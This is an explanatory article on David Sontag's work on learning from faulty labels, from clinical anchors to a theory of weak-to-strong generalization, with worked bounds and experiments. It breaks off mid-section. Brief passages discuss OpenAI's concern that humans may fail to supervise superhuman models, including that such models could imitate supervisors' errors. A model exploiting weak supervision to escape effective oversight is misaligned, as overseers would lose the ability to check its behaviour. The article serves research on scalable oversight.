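# David Sontag on weak-to-strong generalization and the reliability of AI

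## Who is David Sontag, and why did he study learning from faulty labels?

David Sontag is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on machine learning for health care. He is also co-founder and chief executive of Layer Health, a company that uses language models to read patient records. A program that learns from examples usually needs someone to supply the right answer, or label, for each one, and in medicine right answers are scarce and expensive. His group has therefore spent years training models on labels that are cheap but partly wrong. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) connected this work to a question from AI safety, whether people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model becomes more accurate than the source of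 its training labels.

Sontag began in a more abstract field. His 2010 MIT thesis, *Approximate Inference in Graphical Models using LP Relaxations*, dealt with models that represent many uncertain quantities as a network, such as diseases linked to the symptoms they cause. Finding the most probable combination of values is generally too slow because the number of combinations multiplies with each added quantity. A linear programming (LP) relaxation replaces that discrete search with an easier continuous problem, whose solution is sometimes exact and otherwise gives a bound. The thesis won MIT's Sprowls Award. According to the MIT Jameel Clinic's *David Sontag* biography, he then spent a year at Microsoft Research New England and taught at New York University from 2011 to 2016 before joining MIT. There he has led the Clinical Machine Learning Group, whose stated goals are to develop algorithms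 that solve real clinical problems and rigorous methods that could make machine learning safe to deploy where the stakes are high.

His present title at MIT is less clear. On *David Sontag's Home Page* he describes himself as a professor of electrical engineering and computer science, on partial leave for 2025, and chief executive of Layer Health. MIT CSAIL's *David Sontag* profile, last updated on 9 April 2026, lists him as a "Visiting Professor" and still as head of the group. Layer Health called him its chief executive in a 2026 announcement. The CSAIL profile is the more recent of the two MIT pages, so he was probably a visiting professor by spring 2026, with the company as his main job.

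Sontag co-founded Layer Health with Monica Agrawal, Luke Murray and Divya Gopinath, all MIT graduates, according to MIT News. The company's software fills in clinical registries, databases where hospitals record details of, for example, every stroke or heart operation. In November, Pennic (2026) reported in *Banner Health Invests in Layer Health and Adopts Enterprise Clinical Registries Solution* that Banner Health, which runs 33 hospitals, has invested in the company and is moving most of its registry work onto the software.

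### The price of a clinical label

Electronic hospital records hold a lot of data, but getting answers from them is hard. Structured fields such as a patient's problem list are often incomplete, billing codes usually arrive too late to guide treatment, and doctors and nurses record much of what matters in free text. To teach a program to recognise pneumonia from such records, researchers traditionally had clinicians read charts and mark each case. In *Electronic medical record phenotyping using the anchor and learn framework* (2016), Halpern, Horng and colleagues, with Sontag as senior author, pointed out that such projects covered one or two conditions at a time, and that the resulting classifiers often failed at another hospital without adjustment or retraining.

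In their alternative, a physician names a few telltale observations, called anchors, instead of reading charts. An anchor must meet two requirements. First, its presence must almost guarantee the condition. For example, a patient whose notes contain "from nursing home" almost certainly lives in one. The anchor may miss many cases, since nurses have other ways of writing the same thing. Second, once we know whether the patient has the condition, nothing else in the record should help predict whether the anchor appears.

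The program then deletes the anchors from the records, together with the three words on either side of any text anchor, and trains a simple classifier to guess from what remains which records had one. Write x for the rest of the record, y = 1 for a patient who has the condition, and a = 1 for a record with an anchor. The two requirements together give

P(a = 1 | x) = P(a = 1 | y = 1) × P(y = 1 | x).

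The first factor on the right is the same for every patient, so a classifier that predicts the anchor also ranks patients by their probability of having the condition, including patients whose records never contained the anchor. Halpern and colleagues estimated this factor from the classifier's average score on held-out records that had an anchor, then divided each score by it.

They tried this on 273,174 visits to one teaching hospital's emergency department. A single emergency physician defined 42 conditions, spending about ten minutes on each. For eight of these, the researchers also had true labels, because doctors had answered a short question about the patient at the end of the visit. The number of answers ranged from 1,082 for patients on anticoagulants to 62,589 for infection. Classifiers trained on 200,000 records with anchors beat classifiers trained on 5,000 records with doctors'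 answers for every condition except nursing home residence. The anchor classifiers had forty times as many records, but that advantage is realistic, because once a physician has named the anchors, adding more records takes no more of her time.

This is a case of weak supervision, which means training on cheap, incomplete and partly wrong labels. The source of the labels is called the teacher, and it may be a handful of rules or another model. It may mislabel some examples and leave others unlabeled. Its labels are called pseudolabels, and the model that trains on them as if they were true is the student. For example, a teacher for sorting film reviews might use two rules, labeling a review positive if it contains "good" and negative if it contains "bad". Reviews with neither word get no pseudolabel, and a review that says "not good" gets a wrong one.

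### Two views of the same patient

The second requirement on anchors resembles an assumption behind co-training, a method Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed in 1998 for data in which each example has two separate views. For a patient, these might be laboratory results and an X-ray. One model uses only the laboratory results and labels the patients about whom it is most confident. A second model, which uses only the X-rays, trains on those pseudolabels and then labels the patients about whom it is most confident, and the first model trains on these labels in turn. If the two views are independent given the true diagnosis, the first model's mistakes act as random noise in the second model's training data. The X-rays of wrongly labelled patients have nothing in common that would let the second model learn the mistake, and with enough data the noise averages out. Later theorists showed that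 co-training can work under weaker conditions.

*Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (Lang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to language models. Hunter Lang was a doctoral student in Sontag's group. One view was the output of GPT-3, a large model that the researchers could query but not retrain. The other was the internal representation of a text in DeBERTa, a much smaller model. The researchers gave GPT-3 four prompts, each with one solved example, and trained a small model to weigh and combine the four outputs. They then trained this combiner and DeBERTa on each other's labels for five rounds, starting with the most confidently labelled half of the data and adding a tenth each round. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three standard tests: whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), a harder three-way version of that task (CB), and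 sorting questions by the kind of answer they need (TREC).

| Test | GPT-3, one prompt with four examples | Four prompts combined, before co-training | DeBERTa after co-training | DeBERTa trained on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 58.7 | 62.8 | 67.4 | 93.3 |
| CB | 45.2 | 76.8 | 86.2 | 95.2 |
| TREC | 60.2 | 77.2 | 80.6 | 96.7 |

On CB and TREC, most of the improvement over plain GPT-3 came from combining the prompts well. Co-training added another three to ten points, but on RTE accuracy remained well below that of full supervision. The gain on RTE was far larger with T0, an open model whose inner workings the researchers could use. Accuracy rose from 68.9 to 87.0 per cent, compared with 90.6 per cent for the same method with all the true labels.

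On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, co-training with T0 lowered accuracy from 56.4 to 49.1 per cent. Lang and colleagues traced this to the sum of two error rates, the share of true negatives with a positive pseudolabel and the share of true positives with a negative one. When the sum reaches 1, pseudolabels carry no information about the truth. On BoolQ it was 0.93 after the first training step and soon 0.98. On CB, the T0 version improved but ended well below the GPT-3 version, because the first round left T0 only 112 examples to learn from. It overfitted, and the two models came to make nearly identical predictions. On TREC, however, DeBERTa improved on the labels it was trained on for one class of question. Only 39 per cent of the confident pseudolabels from the GPT-3 side were right for that class in the second round, but after training on them, DeBERTa produced confident labels that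 were right 58 per cent of the time.

### Which pseudolabels to keep

Co-training depends on selecting reliable pseudolabels, and *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, a second paper from 2022, studied that selection on its own. Most weak supervision systems trained the student on everything the teacher had labelled. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag found that discarding some of that data usually helps.

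Their selection rule, the cut statistic, needs no true labels. It places each example in the representation of a pretrained model, where similar texts lie close together, and links it to its 20 nearest neighbours. A link is cut if the two examples it joins have different pseudolabels. The rule adds up each example's cut links, giving closer neighbours more weight, and compares the total with what random labelling would produce. It keeps examples with far fewer cut links than expected by chance, because their labels tend to match their neighbours' labels, and drops the rest.

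The researchers tested the rule on seven text datasets with five ways of merging the teacher's rules and two student models, making 70 combinations. Accuracy improved in 61 of them. The average change across all 70 was a gain of 3.65 points, and the largest gain was 19. To choose what fraction of the examples to keep, however, the researchers used examples with true labels, more than 2,500 per dataset on average. Using a hundred worked nearly as well. With none, keeping 60 per cent gave a median gain of 1.7 points, though they picked 60 per cent after seeing the results. Relabelling the outliers to match their neighbours, instead of discarding them, mostly failed. If a teacher is usually wrong on hard cases near the boundary between classes, relabelling spreads its mistakes.

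Why should less data be better? The paper's theory takes a clinical case, in which rules read the radiologist's note and the student sees only the X-ray, and borrows the original assumption of co-training, that note and image are independent given the diagnosis. Let α be the share of positive pseudolabels that are wrong and γ the share of negative ones. Then the student's error, beyond the best that any student of its type could achieve, is at most roughly proportional to

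1/(1 − α − γ) × √(V/m),

where V measures how flexible the type of student is and m is the number of examples with the rarer pseudolabel. Discarding examples shrinks m, which hurts, but it can also shrink α and γ. If selection halves both error rates from 20 to 10 per cent, the bound improves as long as more than about 56 per cent of the examples survive.

The authors acknowledged that the independence assumption is strong. It fails for most text, where teacher and student read the same words. The authors also noted that no existing theory explained why students do well on examples the teacher never labelled.

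### OpenAI's experiment

In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used the same arrangement for a different purpose in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Companies align chatbots largely by having people rate answers and reinforcing the ones they rate highly, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. The researchers asked what happens when people can't, for instance when a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of complicated code. They had a small language model supervise a large one, as a stand-in for humans supervising such a system.

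They first trained a small model on true labels and had it label fresh examples. They then trained a large model on those pseudolabels, and, for comparison, trained the same large model on true labels to find its ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60 and recover none of it.

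On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the pseudolabel, raised the median recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the smallest teacher and largest student. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing. The weakest results came from reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20. This result bears most directly on the original worry because companies use reward models to align chatbots, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human supervision would not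 be enough for superhuman models.

They also listed reasons the analogy may make the method look better than it is. A future model will probably represent in detail how people think, including their errors, so it could imitate its supervisors' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 could imitate a small model's. GPT-4's training text also already contained examples of human-level performance, which may have made its abilities unusually easy to draw out.

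In the experiment, larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller ones did, even though a student trained only to match its teacher should, with unlimited data, learn to copy those errors. The 2024 paper by Lang and colleagues offers a theory of such effects. It treats a small language model as another faulty teacher, alongside the kind of keyword rules already used in health care. OpenAI funded part of the project through a "Superalignment Fast" grant; superalignment is its word for the problem of aligning superhuman models. The US National Science Foundation and a graduate fellowship also supported the authors. The OpenAI grant is not evidence of what Sontag or his co-authors think about the risks of AI.

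## How can a student become more accurate than its teacher?

Lang and colleagues explain their 2024 theory with a film-review rule like the earlier one, except that "incredible" now marks a review as positive and "horrible" as negative. Other reviews get no label and, for simplicity, no review contains both words. The rule wrongly labels a review positive if it calls watching the film "an incredible burden". A student flexible enough to learn the rule can fit its training data perfectly by copying the rule, including its mistakes, so it is unclear why the student would do anything else.

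Some students only copy their teacher. A bag-of-words classifier gives each word a weight and adds them up. If it puts a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative one on "horrible" and zero on every other word, it reproduces every pseudolabel, right or wrong, and has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. Another student is a simple classifier that uses SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. Trained on the same labels, this student departs from the teacher's rule on some reviews and does much better than guessing on reviews that contain neither word. Since the labels are identical, any explanation has to involve the student as well as the teacher.

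### Why earlier theory fell short

A review is covered if the teacher labels it and uncovered if not. The teacher's error rate, α, is the share of covered reviews that it mislabels. The theory assumes that α is below one half and treats each true class separately, so α for truly positive reviews may differ from α for truly negative ones.

Much of the existing theory on wrong labels treats them as noise, as if someone had flipped each correct label with some probability. Such noise averages out with enough data, but a rule mislabels "an incredible burden" every time, so more data only repeats the mistake. Lang and colleagues reject noise models for this reason. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Weak Supervision*, Lang (2025) also contrasts the framework with research on crowdsourcing, which is mostly about how to combine several unreliable labels into one.

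Theories written specifically for weak supervision had a different problem. Lang and colleagues worked out what a 2020 bound by Fu and colleagues implies for the film rule, assuming that both classes are equally common and that the teacher covers them equally often and with the same error rate. The student's error is then at most

P(covered) × 4α(1 − α) + P(uncovered).

The first term comes from comparing each review's true label with what one could infer from the pseudolabel alone. That gap is 2α for a correctly labelled review and 2(1 − α) for a mislabelled one, which averages to 4α(1 − α). If the teacher is wrong on 20 per cent of covered reviews, the bound on the student's error rate on those reviews is 64 per cent. This term is larger than α whenever α is below three quarters, so it can never show pseudolabel correction (the student making fewer errors than the teacher on covered examples).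 The second term counts every uncovered review as an error, although a coin flip would get half of them right. The bound doesn't depend on the student, so it is the same for the bag-of-words classifier and the SentenceBERT one.

### Neighbours and expansion

The new theory starts by giving each example x a neighbourhood N(x), the set of examples counted as similar to it. A review's neighbourhood could be all its fluent paraphrases, or all texts within a certain distance of it in a network's representation. The only formal requirement is symmetry, meaning that if one review is a neighbour of another, the reverse also holds. For example, "Watching it was a horrible burden" is a neighbour of "Watching it was an incredible burden". Both are negative, but the teacher labels only the first correctly.

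A student is robust at an example if it gives that example and all its neighbours the same label. This is usually called adversarial robustness, because even an opponent who picked the worst paraphrase couldn't change the student's answer.

Expansion describes how well two groups of examples are connected. Take groups A and B, and let U be a subset of B. The pair has (c, q)-expansion if

P(N(U) | A) ≥ c × P(U | B) whenever P(U | B) > q.

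In words, if U's share of B is greater than q, then its neighbours make up at least c times that share of A, where c is between 0 and 1. Suppose A is 200 mislabelled reviews, B is 800 correctly labelled ones, and c = 0.5. A set of 400 reviews is half of B, so its neighbours must include at least a quarter of A, or 50 mislabelled reviews. The threshold q excludes very small sets, which may have few neighbours by chance.

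The theorems require this only of subsets that some available student could produce; requiring it of every large subset would be a very strong assumption. For pseudolabel correction, each such subset consists of the correctly labelled examples that a given student gets right and at which it is robust.

### The bound on covered examples

Training pushes down the weak error w, the share of covered examples on which student and teacher disagree. What matters in practice is the true error e, the share on which the student is wrong. On a correctly labelled example, disagreeing with the teacher and being wrong are the same thing. On a mislabelled one, with only two possible labels, they are opposites. If b is the share of mislabelled examples that the student gets right, then

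e = w + α − 2αb.

A perfect copy of the teacher has w = 0 and b = 0, so its true error is α. To correct the teacher's mistakes, the student needs a large b, which expansion guarantees. The correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right have a good share of the mislabelled reviews as neighbours. A robust student gives neighbours the same label, and since all these reviews have the same true label, it gets the mislabelled neighbours right too.

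By the same argument, a robust student that repeats the teacher's mistake on one review must also mislabel the neighbouring reviews that the teacher labelled correctly. This raises the weak error, which training is meant to reduce.

To turn this into a bound, suppose first that the student is robust everywhere. Expansion then makes b at least c times the student's accuracy on the correctly labelled examples. Expressed through its accuracy on all covered examples, 1 − e, this becomes b ≥ c'(1 − e), where

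c' = c / (1 − α + cα).

Substituting this into the equation for e and solving gives the main bound. The full version also allows for a share ρ of covered examples at which the student is not robust:

e ≤ [w − α(2c' − 1) + 2c'αρ] / (1 − 2c'α).

The bound also holds with more than two labels. It applies only if the examples on which the student either disagrees with the teacher or is not robust make up at most 1 − q − α of the covered examples. Otherwise the set of robust right answers might be too small for expansion to apply to it.

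In an invented example, 1,000 covered reviews are all truly positive, and the teacher mislabels 200 of them. The student is wrong on 40 of the 800 correctly labelled reviews and right on 190 of the 200 mislabelled ones. It therefore disagrees with the teacher on 40 + 190 = 230 reviews, more than the 200 the teacher mislabelled, but is wrong on only 40 + 10 = 50. In the formula, α = 0.20, w = 0.23 and the student's true error is 5 per cent.

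Someone who knew only α and w could conclude that the student is wrong on at most 43 per cent of the reviews, the sum of the two. With c = 1 and full robustness, c' is also 1 and the bound is

(0.23 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.05,

exactly the true error. With c = 0.5, c' falls to about 0.56 and the bound rises to about 27 per cent, worse than the teacher's 20. The student hasn't changed, but the weaker assumption no longer rules out much worse students with the same weak error. For instance, a student that is right on 82 of the mislabelled reviews and wrong on 148 of the others also disagrees with the teacher 230 times, and it is wrong on 266 reviews. In this case c has to exceed about 0.67 before the bound guarantees any improvement on the teacher.

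A closer fit to the labels would help. With c = 0.5, a fully robust student that gets most of the correctly labelled reviews right must disagree with the teacher on at least 100 of the 1,000 reviews. A student that reached that minimum would be wrong on at most 100, half as many as the teacher. In general, a robust student that fits the pseudolabels as closely as expansion permits has a true error of at most α(1 − c), so c can be read as the share of the teacher's mistakes that such a student is guaranteed to correct. This also explains why training on labels known to be faulty can make sense. When c is 1, the robust student with the lowest weak error makes no mistakes.

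### Students that can copy

In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Lang and colleagues added a proposition that the expansion condition fails if any available student exactly copies the teacher on the covered examples. Such a student is right on every review the teacher labelled correctly. But where one of those reviews has a mislabelled neighbour, the student gives the two different labels, so it is not robust there. The correctly labelled reviews where it is robust therefore have no mislabelled neighbours, so their expansion is zero.

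The proof overlooks the case where those robust reviews make up no more than a share q of the correctly labelled ones, so that the definition of expansion doesn't apply to them. The theorem still holds, because a copying student would then be non-robust on too many reviews to meet the theorem's other condition.

Taken literally, the proposition is a serious restriction, because a large neural network can usually memorise any labelling of its training data. Whether the theorem applies then depends on which students count as available. For their experiment, Lang and colleagues counted only the classifiers that their training procedure would actually produce from some sample of the data. This is reasonable, because networks that could copy their teachers often don't. Lang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Stanton and others in which this happened, possibly because of how training searches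 for a solution. But the theory then assumes that students won't learn to copy their teachers, and doesn't explain why training leads them away from it.

The theory also doesn't predict that a stronger student will always do better. A richer class of students can fit the pseudolabels more closely, which lowers w and tightens the bound, but it may also contain students that fit the teacher's mistakes, which lowers c and loosens the bound. Lang and colleagues regard the lack of such a prediction as a strength, because in practice the best type of student varies from problem to problem.

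### Examples the teacher never labelled

A second theorem deals with coverage expansion, the student's success on examples without pseudolabels. It assumes two kinds of expansion: the student's mistakes on uncovered reviews must have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and its right answers on those reviews must have enough mislabelled neighbours.

The second requirement looks odd, but both serve the same purpose. If a robust student is wrong on an uncovered review, it is also wrong on that review's correctly labelled neighbours, and there it disagrees with the teacher. If it is right on an uncovered review, it is also right on the mislabelled neighbours, and it disagrees with the teacher there too. Let u be the share of uncovered reviews that the student gets wrong. With full robustness, the weak error must be at least

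(1 − α)cu + αc(1 − u).

Solving for u gives the core of the theorem. With ρ now standing for the share of uncovered examples at which the student is not robust, the full statement is

u ≤ [1 + α/(1 − 2α)] × ρ + max(q, (w − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))).

It holds if w + ρ is less than c(1 − q − α). The maximum includes q because expansion doesn't apply to very small sets of mistakes, so the theorem can never guarantee an error below q.

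Lang and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that needs only the first kind of expansion. With full robustness, this bound is the larger of q and w / (c(1 − α)). The table applies all three bounds to the invented case, with α = 0.20 and w = 0.23. It assumes full robustness, a small q, and uncovered reviews with the same true label as the covered ones. Each figure is the highest error, in per cent, that the bound allows.

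| c | Covered reviews | Uncovered, both kinds of expansion | Uncovered, first kind only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 28.8 |
| 0.75 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 38.3 |
| 0.5 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 57.5 |

The second kind of expansion makes a large difference because it explains some of the disagreement between student and teacher. If correctly labelled examples have mislabelled neighbours, even a perfect student must sometimes disagree with the teacher, and only the remaining disagreement can indicate error. For uncovered reviews, the natural baseline is a coin flip, at 50 per cent. At c = 0.5, the full theorem guarantees only slightly better than that, and the simpler bound doesn't guarantee any improvement over chance.

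None of these formulas includes the share of examples that the teacher covers. If the teacher labels more reviews, each uncovered review has more potential covered neighbours, which may raise c. But the teacher may also have to label harder reviews, which raises α. Lang and colleagues treat the balance between these effects as an empirical question.

### Robustness on average

Under the definition so far, a single odd paraphrase is enough to make a student non-robust on a review. Most language models would fail this test on many inputs, yet researchers see weak-to-strong generalization in students that nobody trained to resist adversarial paraphrases. A theory that required adversarial robustness would therefore leave out many of the cases it was meant to explain.

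Lang and colleagues relax the condition by calling a student η-robust at an example if it gives a randomly chosen neighbour a different label with probability at most η. This is easier to establish. Suppose the student gives a review and a random paraphrase of it different labels with probability γ, averaged over all reviews. By Markov's inequality, a standard result on averages, the student fails to be η-robust on at most a fraction γ/η of reviews. If γ is 1 per cent and η is 10 per cent, that is at most a tenth. Every review may still have some paraphrase that the student labels differently.

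Both theorems still hold with η-robustness in place of full robustness if the data satisfy a stronger form of expansion, called robust expansion. Suppose most mislabelled reviews are connected to correctly labelled ones only through a few rare phrasings. An η-robust student could change its answer on those phrasings, and its correct answers would then not spread to the reviews the teacher mislabelled. Robust expansion rules this out by requiring the inequality with c to hold even after some of a set's neighbours are removed. The condition weights each link between two neighbours by the probabilities of the two examples. The removed neighbours can carry up to a share η of the set's total link weight, and they are chosen to leave the smallest possible neighbourhood.

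If c stays at 1 in the invented case and the student fails to be η-robust on a tenth of the reviews, the bound rises from 5 to about 12 per cent. A larger η would reduce these failures but also allow more of the neighbourhood to be discarded, which makes a high c harder to achieve.

### What the theory adds to older results

The case c = 1 is an idealisation, but it holds in Blum and Mitchell's original co-training setting, for instance when the teacher sees only laboratory results and the student only X-rays. Lang and colleagues define two patients as neighbours if their X-rays are identical. The student then necessarily gives neighbours the same label, so it is robust everywhere. Because the two views are independent given the true label, any set of X-rays is equally common among patients whom the teacher labelled correctly, labelled wrongly or left unlabelled. This gives c = 1 and q =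 0, and both theorems reduce to the bound that Lang and colleagues attribute to Blum and Mitchell's 1998 paper:

true error ≤ (w − α) / (1 − 2α).

The new theorems extend this result to views that are only partly independent, and to cases where both models read the same text. Here c is no longer known to be 1, so its value has to be determined.

The closest predecessor is a 2020 paper by Wei and colleagues on self-training, in which a model learns from pseudolabels that an earlier classifier produced. The paper also uses expansion, and its bound on the student's error can fall below the teacher's error. However, as Lang and colleagues restate the theorem, it requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of each class. The theorem doesn't account for missing labels, so the only direct way to apply it to weak supervision is to count them as mistakes. The teacher must then label more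 than two thirds of the examples, and a rule that looks for two particular words will not label that many.

Even with full coverage, the two results apply to different students. Lang and colleagues rewrote a more general theorem from the same paper in their own terms. This older theorem needs expansion in the opposite direction, meaning that the student's mistakes on mislabelled examples must have enough correctly labelled neighbours, with c above α/(1 − α). When c = 1 and q = 0, it also covers only students whose weak error is no higher than α. In that setting, only a student with no true errors has a weak error that low, and no finite training sample can guarantee such a student. The older theorem does not cover the student in the invented case, whose weak error is 23 per cent against the teacher's error rate of 20 per cent, but the new bound correctly limits that student's true error to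 5 per cent.

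## How well does the theory hold up against tests and other explanations?

Lang and colleagues tested their theory in one experiment, on 50,000 IMDb film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. They set aside half of the reviews for testing. Their teacher was the rule based on "incredible" and "horrible". If a review contained both words, the more frequent one decided its label. The rule labelled only 6 per cent of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT. The researchers trained it five times, each on a different random 80 per cent of the training reviews that the rule had labelled.

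The student averaged 81.8 per cent accuracy on the test reviews, against 89.4 for the same classifier trained on true labels. A bag-of-words student reached only 50.1 per cent, although it could reach 84.9 with true labels. This student matched the teacher's label on every covered review and labelled all the others negative. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each kind of test review.

| Test reviews | Share of all reviews | Teacher | Bag of words | SentenceBERT |
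|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, negative | 4 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Covered, positive | 2 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Uncovered, negative | 46 | none | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Uncovered, positive | 48 | none | 0.0 | 74.9 |

True labels did not inflate the SentenceBERT result. Many studies use them to decide when to stop training, which raises accuracy considerably. Lang and colleagues used only the teacher's labels for this, and they did not tune the training settings.

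### Measuring expansion

High accuracy alone doesn't show that expansion caused it, so the researchers also tried to measure c. For each review the teacher had mislabelled, they needed a neighbour it would label correctly. A paraphrasing model first rewrote the review without either of the two words, and GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence to include the right one. "An incredible burden" became "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". A classifier trained on true labels rejected any paraphrase whose sentiment seemed to have changed.

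The researchers estimated c for a given student by dividing the share of mislabelled reviews whose new neighbour the student gets right by the share of correctly labelled reviews that it gets right. The theorem needs the lowest ratio among all available students, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it, so they used the lowest among the five students they trained. The table gives the results for covered reviews, with error rates in per cent. The student's errors are the worst of the five runs.

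| Covered reviews | Teacher's error (α) | c | Weak error (w) | Bound on true error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11 | 0.85 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Positive | 33 | 0.50 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

For negative reviews, the bound is below the teacher's error rate, so the theory predicts pseudolabel correction, which did occur. For positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error rate, and the worst student did slightly worse than the teacher. Lang and colleagues conclude that the theory distinguishes the two cases. That conclusion is a little generous, because a high bound only means that improvement isn't guaranteed. The average student was two points more accurate than the teacher on positive reviews, though accuracy varied by more than that between runs.

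The older self-training theorem of Wei and colleagues does not cover the positive reviews, because it requires expansion of more than 0.49 in the opposite direction and the measured value was 0.32.

On uncovered reviews, the researchers measured the two kinds of expansion separately. Let c₁ describe how uncovered reviews expand to correctly labelled ones, and c₂ how they expand to mislabelled ones. For a fully robust student, the argument behind the theorem then limits the error on uncovered reviews to

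(w − αc₂) / ((1 − α)c₁ − αc₂).

For positive reviews, c₁ was 0.75 and c₂ was 0.55. The bound on error was 33 per cent, and the worst student's error was 29 per cent. For negative reviews, the bound was 37 per cent and the worst student's error was 16 per cent. All four error figures are below the 50 per cent expected from a coin flip.

The bound for negative reviews, however, is sensitive to small changes in the weak error. Its c₁ was only 0.16, which leaves a denominator of about 0.04. If the weak error had been 13 per cent instead of 12, the bound would have risen to roughly 65 per cent. The low c₁ means that the student rarely misclassified paraphrases of reviews that had contained "horrible", compared with other uncovered negative reviews. Perhaps people who use that word write reviews that are easy to classify even without it.

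### How much can one experiment support?

Lang and colleagues describe their experiments as "limited in scope" and their search for the worst c as a heuristic. They used one dataset and a teacher based on two words. They did not test a small language model as the teacher, the case that connects the theory to AI safety.

The measured c could be too high or too low. Five students are unlikely to include the worst one available, so the estimate may be too high and the bounds too optimistic. The researchers also generated neighbours by one particular procedure and missed any others, which pushes the estimate down. They proved that an estimate from a large enough sample can't be much too high for any available student, but the samples here are too small for that guarantee. So few reviews are covered that the test set contains only about 100 mislabelled negative reviews and 165 mislabelled positive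 ones, which makes the theorem's margin of error greater than 1, when c itself lies between 0 and 1.

The researchers also left non-robustness out of the computed bounds, as if the student always gave neighbours the same label. This matters mainly for uncovered negative reviews, where non-robustness on 3 or 4 per cent of them would be enough to push the bound past 50 per cent. For covered negative reviews, the student could be non-robust on about a quarter of them and the theory would still predict an improvement on the teacher.

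Lang and colleagues repeated the measurements several times while developing different versions of the bounds, so the close match between bound and error on covered reviews is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. A much better test would be to fix the formulas first and then apply them to a new dataset.

The check also needs true labels, both to find the teacher's mistakes and to train the classifier that vets the paraphrases. So it can explain a benchmark result, but someone without true labels can't use it to decide whether to trust a student. The paper also doesn't offer a new training method. It suggests looking for a combination of neighbourhood and student type that expands well, then training the student to fit the pseudolabels while staying as robust as possible.

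### Does disagreement with the teacher help or hurt?

Other researchers have explained weak-to-strong generalization without relying on expansion. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted the work of Lang and colleagues among several theories and said the field still lacked a universal one.

The best-known alternative seems to contradict it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied models that predict a number, with error measured as the average squared difference. They call the student's error on the teacher's labels the misfit, and proved that

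student's true error ≤ teacher's true error − misfit.

So the guaranteed gain grows as the student disagrees more with its teacher, whereas more disagreement weakens the guarantee in Lang and colleagues' bound.

The inequality of Charikar and colleagues depends on three assumptions. The set of available students must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two students in the set is also in the set. The set must include a student that gives the right answers. Training must find the student in the set that is closest to the teacher. In the geometric proof, the trained student is the projection of the teacher onto the set, and a version of Pythagoras' theorem relates the distances between teacher, student and truth.

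Suppose two paraphrases of a review both deserve a score of 5, and the teacher gives them 8 and 4. A student that must give both the same score gets closest to the teacher with 6. The teacher's average squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and the misfit between student and teacher is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The student's error is 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student is more accurate than the teacher because it can't reproduce the teacher's inconsistency.

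This example also suggests how the two results are related. In the theory of Lang and colleagues, expansion also forces a robust student to disagree with its teacher, by at least αc if the student is accurate. At that minimum, the student's true error is at most α(1 − c), which equals α − w. This is the same inequality, with disagreement on labels in place of squared distance. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student disagrees no more than it has to, so all of its misfit counts as gain. Lang and colleagues allow the student to disagree more, and their bound counts any extra disagreement as possible error.

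The IMDb students disagreed with their teacher somewhat more than they were forced to. On positive reviews, the forced disagreement was about 17 per cent and the actual disagreement was up to 29 per cent. Subtracting 29 from the teacher's error of 33 per cent would give a true error of 4 per cent for the student, but the student's true error reached 35 per cent. For negative reviews, the subtraction gives a negative number. The formula fails here because classifiers that answer only yes or no don't form a convex set, as the average of a yes and a no is neither. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) have since extended the misfit result beyond squared error.

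The misfit account has a practical advantage because researchers can measure misfit without true labels. Charikar and colleagues report that the gain matched the misfit almost exactly in their experiments on synthetic and real data. They also suggest choosing among several weak teachers by picking the one with the smallest value of error minus misfit, though this requires an estimate of the teacher's error. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) also addresses how to choose a supervisor, focusing on what the student inherits from it.

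*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why differences between the models can help. Fine-tuning often changes a model in only a few directions. If the teacher and student rely on different features, much of the teacher's random error lies in directions the student doesn't use, and it averages out over many pseudolabels. The film rule is different because its errors are systematic.

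### Why don't students copy?

The expansion theory leaves open why training so often avoids copying the teacher. Several rival accounts address that gap directly.

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analysed a simplified classification problem in which the teacher's labels are barely better than random. Their student has more parameters than training examples, so it can fit every pseudolabel, right or wrong. Depending on the settings, it then either classifies new examples correctly or does no better than guessing. In the successful case, the overfitting is "benign" because the memorised mistakes have almost no effect on new examples. This is compatible with expansion because the theorems measure weak error over all covered examples, not only those in the training sample. A student can therefore match the teacher perfectly on the sample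 and still disagree with it elsewhere.

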